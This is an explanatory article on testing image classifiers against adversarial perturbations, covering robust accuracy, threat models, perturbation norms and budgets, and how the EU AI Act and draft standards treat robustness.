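# Testing classifiers against adversarial perturbations before deployment, alongside clean accuracy

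## Clean accuracy, adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it labels correctly. Adversarial robustness testing measures how often it still picks the right class after someone has deliberately altered the inputs. A classifier can have very high clean accuracy and still mislabel most of the same images after an attacker changes their pixels by amounts too small to see, so measuring both kinds of performance before release requires two tests and two reported numbers. Most of the measured evidence comes from image classifiers, and some of it does not carry over to text, where an attacker has to replace whole characters or words instead of changing values slightly.

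### From an image to a label

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* divides them into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. Each number takes one of 256 brightness levels. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one level is a step of 1/255.

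A neural network passes the 3,072 numbers through layers of arithmetic with adjustable coefficients called weights. It outputs ten raw scores called logits, one per class, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the label is cat.

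The loss measures how badly the classifier did on one input. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 1.41 if it is a dog. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases. Training computes the slopes for the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in a set of lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that someone attacking a finished model keeps the weights fixed, computes the slopes for the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

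To measure clean accuracy, a tester runs the classifier on images that were not used in training and counts the correct labels. On the CIFAR-10 test set, 9,000 correct labels out of 10,000 make 90%. The choice of test images gives this figure a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which would rise to nearly 1 point with only 1,000 images. The larger uncertainty is whether the inputs the classifier receives in use will resemble the test images. Mądry and Kolter, in the conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, describe this as a limitation of the whole framework of supervised learning, because the two differ in practice. An attacker deliberately creates inputs that differ from the test images.

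### The first findings

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made to an input on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong while the true label stays the same. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its report on attacks against machine learning, traces early instances to 1988 and to work in 2004 on spam filters, which were linear classifiers that spammers could evade. In 2013 two groups, one led by Christian Szegedy and the other by Battista Biggio, independently found that an attacker can use gradients to search for these perturbations. Szegedy's group, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2014, showed that the method worked on deep networks for image classification and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

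Two of the group's results caused most of the surprise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. An image altered to fool one network also often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training images. This second result made it hard to attribute the failure to a flaw in one particular model.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then showed that an attack takes little effort. Their method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at 0.007, less than two brightness levels, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph of a panda. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25, and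 a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read these digits easily, even though ε is a quarter of the brightness range, because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

These were undefended networks, and defences have improved since. NIST still listed the problem as unsolved in 2025, and the better defences lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones, finds that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary clean accuracy than early ones did, though a substantial gap remains.

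### Why tiny changes add up

The mechanism is easier to see in a linear classifier than in a deep network. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It labels the image a cat if the total is positive and a dog if it is negative. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

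To push a cat towards dog, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then takes 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, off the total. That is nothing much on its own. But all 3,072 contributions point the same way, and together they come to

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

An image that scored 0.5, which the classifier labelled a cat, now scores −0.46 and is labelled a dog. The label also flips for any other image whose margin, the distance of its score from zero, is less than 0.96. On a real image the shift is somewhat smaller, because pixels that are already fully black or white can move only one way. In general the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which Goodfellow and colleagues write as ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Larger images have more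 pixels but the same limit on each, so the largest possible shift grows with the number of pixels if the weights stay about the same size. It would not grow if the weights shrank in proportion to the number of pixels.

Random noise of the same strength has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0003 multiplied by the square root of 3,072, or about 0.017. The attacker's change is about 55 times as effective, even though every pixel moves by the same amount in both cases, because the attacker chooses the direction in which each pixel moves.

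Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25.

They went on to argue that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. The success of such a quick attack, which treats the network as if it were linear, supports this argument. Later measurements suggest that this is not the full explanation. Many modern networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version tend to lie many pieces apart. The direction of the attack even crosses more pieces than a random direction does, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. Mądry, Makelov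 and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also found perturbations that worked while pointing partly against the gradient at the original image. The sum above is therefore exact for a linear classifier but only an aid to intuition for a deep one.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training images without accounting for an attacker. Mądry and colleagues conclude in their lecture notes that it is unsurprising when the resulting classifier is vulnerable, because nothing in its training required robustness.

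### Robust accuracy, and why an attack can only overstate it

Write Δ for the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. (ε is the perturbation budget, and choosing it is a problem in its own right.) An image counts as robustly correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change in Δ. Robust accuracy is the share of such images in the whole test set:

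robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ ]

Here N is the number of test images, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its true label and f is the label the classifier gives. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the most widely used public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses this definition. Δ includes leaving the image unchanged, so an image the classifier already gets wrong never counts towards robust accuracy, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

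The "for every" condition makes robust accuracy hard to calculate exactly. If each of an image's 3,072 values may move by up to eight levels in either direction, the image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted variants (a number with 3,780 digits), which is too many to test. The exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is fast in all cases.

Testers therefore run an attack, a guided search of a tiny part of Δ for a variant that the classifier gets wrong. If the attack finds one, the image is not robust. If it finds none, the tester cannot tell whether none exists or the search was too weak, and counts the image as correct either way, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, which is often well below the true value.

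The upper bound can be well above the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a stronger set of attacks. In all cases but one they obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. The defences were unchanged, so the drops came from the better attacks. RobustBench accordingly has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has produced. For the top CIFAR-10 model in 2021, RobustBench's standard attacks gave 66.58%, and one additional attack lowered this to 66.56%. Such close agreement between different attacks is reassuring, but it does not prove that the figure is accurate.

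The definition of a successful attack also matters. Attacks usually work by raising the loss, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) defines an adversarial example as the permitted input with the highest loss. Croce and Hein require the predicted label to change and treat the loss as a proxy. Their definition is the right one for counting errors, because the loss can rise without changing the label. In the earlier cat example, raising the loss from 0.41 to 0.6 would still leave cat with about 55% of the probability.

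Some attacks try to cause an error within a fixed budget ε. Others look for the smallest change that causes an error; *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls these minimum-norm attacks. They can also be used to estimate robust accuracy. The tester assigns a distance of zero to every image the classifier already gets wrong, then calculates the share of images for which the smallest damaging change found is larger than ε. One run gives an estimate for every budget.

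### One test, several percentages

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. A tester then attacks those 900, and 540 keep their correct label. These counts give four different percentages.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 540 of 1,000 | 54% |
| Accuracy among the initially correct | 540 of 900 | 60% |
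| Attack success rate | 360 of 900 | 40% |

Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose a second classifier gets only 700 of the 1,000 images right without an attack, and still gets 490 of those right under attack. Its attack success rate is 30%, which looks better than the first classifier's 40%. But its robust accuracy is only 49%, so a user under attack would get fewer correct answers from it than from the first classifier. A low attack success rate can mean that the classifier had already failed on the difficult images before the attack.

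Tools and papers name these figures differently. *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for the HEART software library for testing models under attack, uses "robust" performance for the figure over all samples and "adversarial" performance for the figure over only the samples the model classified correctly before the attack. In the table these are 54% and 60%, and a reader could easily confuse the two names.

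*Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines robustness as accuracy on a test set in which an adversarial version replaces every image. This resembles the calculation behind the 54%, but the formula does not check whether the classifier got the original image right. If an attack happened to make the classifier label 10 of the 100 initially misclassified images correctly, the result would be 55%. The discrepancy is usually small, but a robustness percentage means little unless the reader knows which images are in the denominator and how the test counted those that were initially misclassified.

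### Noise, weather and changed data

Classifiers also fail without an attacker, for example when snow falls on the lens, a sensor adds grain, or a hospital's new scanner renders tissue slightly differently from the one that produced the training images. Robustness to such changes is separate from adversarial robustness, and researchers measure it with a different statistic. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, which applies common corruptions to ImageNet photographs. The score is the average accuracy over all corrupted images, across types and degrees of corruption. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) makes the same distinction between average performance over realistic changes and worst-case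 performance under tailored ones.

Wong (2022), in the university notes *Adversarial*, points out that accidental and adversarial changes can be of the same kind. A slight rotation can come from a badly mounted camera or from an attacker; the difference is that the attacker chooses it. If one permitted change in a million causes an error on an image, a tester who draws changes at random will almost certainly find no errors. The image still counts as a failure for robust accuracy, because an attacker needs only that one change.

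*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An earlier experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports this. They trained a network on digits with random noise added to every pixel at the attack's full strength. Its error rate under their attack was 86.2%, only slightly better than the 89.4% of a network trained without noise or adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

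Robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to common ones are not completely separate. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already learned to bypass still gave substantial protection against common perturbations. A developer could therefore see a real improvement on corrupted images from a method that does little to stop an attacker.

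## Why classifiers are tested before release, and what the rules ask

A developer who releases a classifier based on clean accuracy alone assumes that nobody will choose inputs to make it fail. This assumption is harmless for many uses, and some researchers argue that most applications do not need a robust model. But when someone would gain from a wrong label, developers have good practical reasons to measure robust accuracy before release. The legal reasons are weaker than they may look, because although European Union law will require the providers of some classifiers to take measures against adversarial perturbations, it does not prescribe a particular test or set a passing score.

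### Errors an attacker can choose and repeat

A bank might use a classifier that checks photographs of identity cards and catches 99% of the forgeries in its test set. An ordinary forgery then has about a 1% chance of getting through, provided that real forgeries resemble the ones in the test set. A forger who can calculate adversarial perturbations submits different images, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how many of those the classifier would catch. The forger's success rate could be 5% or 95%, and the bank would have to run an attack to find out.

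In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) consider good performance under ordinary test conditions insufficient in healthcare, transport, criminal justice and finance. They add that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to another.

Ordinary errors are also hard to exploit. The forger does not know which forgery in a hundred will pass, and only about two of 200 different forgeries would be accepted. But a classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same label every time. A forger who finds one altered image that passes can therefore submit it 200 times, or sell it, and expect it to work until someone notices. The forger may not need access to the bank's classifier to prepare the image, since perturbations made for one network often fool others.

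This argument is weaker when the attacker cannot control the exact pixel values the classifier receives, for instance because the bank's own camera photographs a printed card under changing light. The bank can also block an image it has seen before, but the classifier still has the same weakness, and the forger can calculate another image.

Removing the weakness usually means retraining, which also changes the classifier's other errors, so the developer has to measure both clean and robust accuracy again. A draft standard from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) would require anyone who re-evaluates a neural network during its working life to repeat the initial verification and validation. The draft also covers changes to a network's numerical precision, which engineers sometimes make to fit particular hardware and which can affect robustness without any retraining. A tester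 should therefore attack the version that will be released, which may differ from the one that came out of training.

A developer who finds a weakness before release has to retrain and retest the classifier. If the weakness is found after release, the developer also has to replace every deployed copy, and attackers may already be exploiting it. Checks after release are still necessary, and NIST argues for continuous monitoring.

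### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places heavier duties on systems that pose more risk. Its rules on accuracy and robustness apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. A system covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it is a product that needs a third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. A program that sorts holiday photographs is outside both annexes, so the robustness rules don't apply to it even if it is easy to fool.

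Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties in five paragraphs. They fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", maintained consistently throughout the system's life, but does not define "appropriate". Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, read this as acknowledging that such methods are still lacking.

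Paragraph 3 comes closest to requiring figures. The provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The paragraph does not mention robustness, so a provider whose classifier scores 90% on unaltered images and 54% under attack could satisfy it by reporting only the 90%. Article 13 of the Act, which covers the information that providers owe to the organisations using their systems, also requires the instructions to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. It does not require a percentage or specify that the test must include an attack.

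Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise in the system or its surroundings. Backup plans can help provide this resilience. Systems that keep learning after release also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Only paragraph 5 deals with attackers. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It names adversarial examples alongside other threats such as poisoned training data. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks, but only "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

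"Where appropriate" leaves a provider room to argue that measures are unnecessary. If a classifier sees only images from a sealed camera inside a factory, the provider can plausibly claim that nobody can alter them. That claim would be much harder to defend for a system that accepts uploads from the public. The paragraph also requires measures rather than tests. A filter that rejects suspicious images would count as a way to detect attacks, for example, but the provider would have to attack the filter to show that it works.

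Article 15 sets no minimum for clean or robust accuracy, and it specifies no perturbation budget or list of attacks. The general duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, which requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds that they choose in advance. If strangers can send inputs to a high-risk classifier, its provider would probably need to do some adversarial testing to show compliance, but the Act does not specify how much testing is required or what results are good enough.

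Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that compliance must be checked through either the provider's own internal control procedure or an assessment by an outside body, and that both need verifiable evidence. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Later dates, and older systems

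None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. Under its Article 1(40), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Act's general starting date had been 2 August 2026. According to the recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, the postponement was due to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

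Article 1(39) also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date from the Act, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, the exemption covers new units of the same type and model, so a company could keep selling an old design for years.

The exemption gives providers an incentive to leave a flawed design alone. Suppose a provider discovers in 2029 that a classifier it first sold in 2027 is easy to fool. The exemption continues if the provider doesn't change the design, but a significant redesign would bring the full set of duties, including a conformity assessment. Whether retraining the same network on adversarial examples counts as a significant redesign is debatable.

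The requirements may also change for some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 because a product law, such as the one on medical devices, already gives equivalent protection. Article 15 does not apply directly to machinery or civil aviation. Instead, new machinery rules must reflect the Act's requirements by 2 August 2028, and the Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The amendments to the machinery and aviation laws do not mention adversarial testing.

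### Standards still in draft

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU requests to support a particular law and then cites in its Official Journal. Providers do not have to follow them, but the authorities presume that a provider who follows a standard has met the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for AI standards in May 2023. Tamponi and colleagues report that the original deadline was 30 April 2025.

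The relevant standard for adversarial perturbations is prEN 18282, CEN/CLC's draft *Artificial intelligence* standard on cybersecurity, which supports Article 15(5). CEN sent the draft to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and publication is expected in January 2027. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the standard as under development in July. Because the standard is still a draft, following it gives no presumption of conformity.

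The draft covers decisions that Article 15 of the Act leaves open. One clause is on adversarial testing, with subclauses on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and making assumptions about what the attacker knows. Another sets out acceptance criteria, the results that count as a pass. A provider who cannot reasonably apply a technique may use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. The introduction states that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

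Work on the companion standard for accuracy and robustness is further behind. In May 2025 the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry on the website of DIN, the German standards body, described a Part 2, prEN 18229-2, that would cover both subjects. In a guide published that December, the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) told companies to expect this text to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency and had no entry for accuracy or robustness. A later DIN entry keeps the old title, but its summary is entirely about transparency.

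On 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first group of providers has to comply, the committee began work on two new parts. DIN lists Part 4 as accuracy and Part 5 as robustness, which suggests that the committee has split the original subject in two. If the plan holds, three separate documents will cover accuracy, robustness and resistance to attacks, although a developer often has to give up some of one to get more of another.

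The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report giving an overview. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which provide mathematical proofs. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the December 2025 draft that would require repeated tests at re-evaluation.

Under the Part 3 draft, a developer starts by writing down which perturbations the network should withstand, why they matter for its intended use, and how to measure success. The developer must also set and justify thresholds no later than the design stage. Setting them this early keeps the developer from choosing thresholds to fit the results. Later tests measure performance against those thresholds, applying each perturbation separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations. Once the network is in use, the developer regularly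 collects fresh data and checks it against the same thresholds, more often for riskier uses.

The draft defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Statistical tests can only sample those circumstances, so they don't replace testing with an attack. The draft has a separate clause on measuring adversarial robustness. Like the rest of the series, the draft would bind a developer only if a law, a contract or the developer's own policy required it.

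In the United States, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to limit the damage. The new edition concentrates on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, so image classifiers are not its main subject.

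The draft does not require anyone to test a classifier, and finalising it would not change that. NIST's broader framework for managing AI risks is also voluntary. NIST intends the draft, like the 2025 edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. This has some value on its own, since two robustness figures are comparable only if both testers made the same assumptions about the attacker.

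### Robustness or cybersecurity?

Machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to attackers, or adversarial robustness, as one form of robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that Article 15 instead places it under the cybersecurity duty in paragraph 5. On their reading, the robustness duty in paragraph 4 covers unintentional failures.

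They also find the terms ambiguous. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but simply "resilient" to attackers. The second wording could be read as stricter, because it makes no allowance for what is technically possible, or as weaker, because it does not demand the provider's best effort. The weaker reading seems more plausible because the next sentence of the paragraph calls for solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Also, no known defence makes image classifiers fully resistant, so an absolute duty would keep many of them off the market.

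Nolte and colleagues also discuss a difficulty with the role of accuracy. In paragraph 3, "accuracy" more naturally means performance under normal conditions, because the Act lists robustness and cybersecurity separately. A strict reader might still argue that the paragraph requires the provider to declare robust accuracy, since it is a kind of accuracy.

Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, and meets certain of that law's conditions. If resistance to adversarial perturbations is a cybersecurity requirement, a provider might therefore satisfy it through a general product-security procedure. The recitals limit this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers, so much will depend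 on whether those declarations deal with adversarial examples specifically.

The label can also affect which test a developer runs. AESIA's guide covers robustness and treats protection against adversarial attacks as a contribution from cybersecurity. One of its examples is a classifier that detects false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random using a general Spanish vocabulary, and checks whether the classification stays stable. This is a sensible test of whether single keywords sway the classifier too much. But a company that ran only this test could think it had tested for robustness when it had never run an adversarial attack.

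Buscemi and colleagues instead place resistance to attacks under technical robustness and safety in their list of checks for compliance with the Act. They verify it through red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. Their check is whether the provider carries out adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. This is a useful starting point for an inspector, but a provider who ran only one weak attack could also pass.

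### Standards by sector, or claims an auditor can check

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard cannot fix these problems, because robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model, as they illustrate with two medical image classifiers.

In one study, researchers tested a classifier that detects a form of kidney cancer in tissue slides, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States without running any attacks. Both groups compared the classifier's AUROC before and after the attacks or the switch to US images. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased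 image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Only the kidney study also reported an attack success rate.

The comparison shows that two research groups chose very different tests for similar systems, but it is weaker evidence that the systems need different tests. Someone who would profit from a false diagnosis, for instance in an insurance claim, might alter an X-ray as readily as a tissue slide. The kidney classifier also had to handle images from a different source than its training data. A common minimum test for all medical image classifiers would be compatible with both examples.

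Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding standards for each field that list the relevant perturbations. Standards bodies would also maintain a collection of recommended methods, which providers could help update as attacks improve. The Commission's research centre instead wants a few general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues reply that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies explicitly provides for specifications by field and use. That wording gives them a good case, but time is the greater obstacle, since CEN and CENELEC are already late with the general standards.

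Owotogbe and colleagues want providers to state a robustness claim that an auditor can check, and providers could do this now. They would name the system or model under test, the conditions, and the result that counts as acceptable. For example, a provider might claim that a particular version of a classifier labels at least 50% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker with full access can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. To examine the evidence, the auditor needs enough access to the classifier, because someone who sees only its outputs cannot directly repeat an attack that uses its gradients.

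The researchers reviewed 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records, to work out what an audit should cover, and derived 43 requirements. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers. People can easily agree that a sensible-sounding requirement is relevant, and the researchers have not yet evaluated how well the list works in real audits. Their format also lets whoever writes the claim choose the 50% figure, so an auditor could confirm a claim that is true but too modest to protect anyone.

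## Deciding which changes the attacker may make

An auditor can check the sample claim about CIFAR-10 because it describes the attacker, who has full access and can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Security researchers call such a description a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. If a developer says only that a classifier is robust, a critic can paint over the whole image and call the result a failure, and the developer can answer that this attack didn't count.

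Writing the threat model before running any attack settles in advance which changes count as a fair test, for critics as well as the developer. If the developer claimed robustness up to a stated size of change, a larger change that fools the classifier may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

### Goal, knowledge and queries

An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Robust accuracy as defined earlier assumes an untargeted attack. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a tester who counts only targeted successes will report robust accuracy that is at least as high, and often higher.

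In many security uses, the attacker benefits from only one kind of error. Someone who writes malware wants the detector to call it harmless, and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless app. The tester should attack only the malicious samples and report how many the detector still catches. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. The detector catches all 100 before the attack, and the attack gets 60 of them through. Accuracy over the whole set falls by 6 points, while the share of malware caught falls from 100% to 40%.

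A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and any defence added to it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be probabilities for every class or just the winning label. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box test, because designs leak. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a single random vector that the developer adds to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting that from the actual output.

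Each input the attacker submits is a query. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), which describes a defence against attackers who see only labels, states that these attackers keep their queries few because repeated queries cost money and raise the risk of detection. If a test relies on a query limit, the tester has to state it as a number, per image or per account, and somebody has to enforce it in the released system. The limit does not stop an attacker who prepares the image on another network and submits it once.

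### A real adversary or the worst case

These choices depend on the purpose of the test. If it is meant to predict how the classifier will fare against likely attackers, the tester needs evidence about who would gain from an error, what they can see and how their inputs reach the classifier. Carlini and colleagues remark that real attackers may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, although researchers often use this scenario. The tester also has to repeat the test when these facts change, for instance when the model's weights leak.

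The other purpose is to find out how badly the classifier can fail. The tester assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the system and no query limit, whether or not such an attacker exists. This stress test is useful even for a system nobody is expected to attack, because a deliberate search can find rare failures that random trials would miss. It requires the developer to hand over the weights and the tester to design attacks for the particular defence. Both must also be willing to publish a figure that may look alarming and does not estimate how often the released system will be fooled.

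If two attackers may make the same changes and differ only in what they know, a classifier that truly withstands the better-informed attacker also withstands the other, and one that fails against the worse-informed attacker fails against both. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) relies on the second point. Its attacker knows roughly which website features a phishing detector examines but has no access to the model's parameters, training data or scores, and can only remove suspicious features. If such an attacker can evade the detector with little effort, a more capable one can too. A good result against the weak attacker would have been much less informative.

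### Measuring the size of a change to an image

For images, testers usually limit the distance, measured by a norm, between the original and the version the attacker alters. The symbol δᵢ denotes the change to the i-th pixel value.

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, Σ |δᵢ|.
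- L0 is the number of values that change at all.

Take an image with only four brightness values. One attacker moves every value by two levels, and another moves a single value by eight.

| Distance, in brightness levels | Change of +2, −2, +2, −2 | Change of +8, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2 | 8 |
| L2 | √16 = 4 | √64 = 8 |
| L1 | 8 | 8 |
| L0 (a count) | 4 | 1 |

An L∞ limit of four levels permits only the first change, an L0 limit of one value permits only the second, and both changes have the same L1 distance. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, all the distances except L0 are divided by 255. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) defines L0 as the number of changed pixels. A colour pixel holds three values, so counting values instead of pixels can triple L0, and a threat model should state which it counts.

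### The customary budgets

On CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow an L∞ distance of 8/255, an L2 distance of 0.5 or an L1 distance of 12. On ImageNet, the usual limits are 4/255 for L∞, 3.0 for L2 and 40 for L1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses these as reference values and notes that L0 has no established benchmark.

The three CIFAR-10 limits allow very different changes to an image. Under L∞, the attacker can change all 3,072 values by eight levels each. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels to every value, or a change of half the brightness range to a single value. An L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker turn four black pixels white. Changing every value by eight levels gives an L2 distance of 1.74 and an L1 distance of about 96, far outside the other two budgets.

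These limits are conventions that make results comparable, and they aren't based on measurements of what real attackers do. Researchers keep them small because they assume that a small change won't alter an image's true label, though this isn't true of every image. An attacker has no reason to stay within the limit if a larger change also works. For example, a forged identity card is still a forgery however many pixels the forger edits.

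Carlini and colleagues accept that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails within such a limit will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This argument is convincing for a website that accepts uploaded files, but less so when the attacker cannot control the exact pixel values.

The choice of budget can also decide which classifier looks better. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models using AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one had 71.1% robust accuracy and the other 58.9%, but the order reversed at larger budgets. When they re-ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. Some of those budgets may be too large or too small to matter, but a developer choosing between two models should at least test budgets on either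 side of the usual one. The researchers recommend publishing the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

### The worst of several norms

A classifier trained to resist one kind of change can be weak against another. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L∞ leaderboard under several norms. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm, L1, than under L∞.

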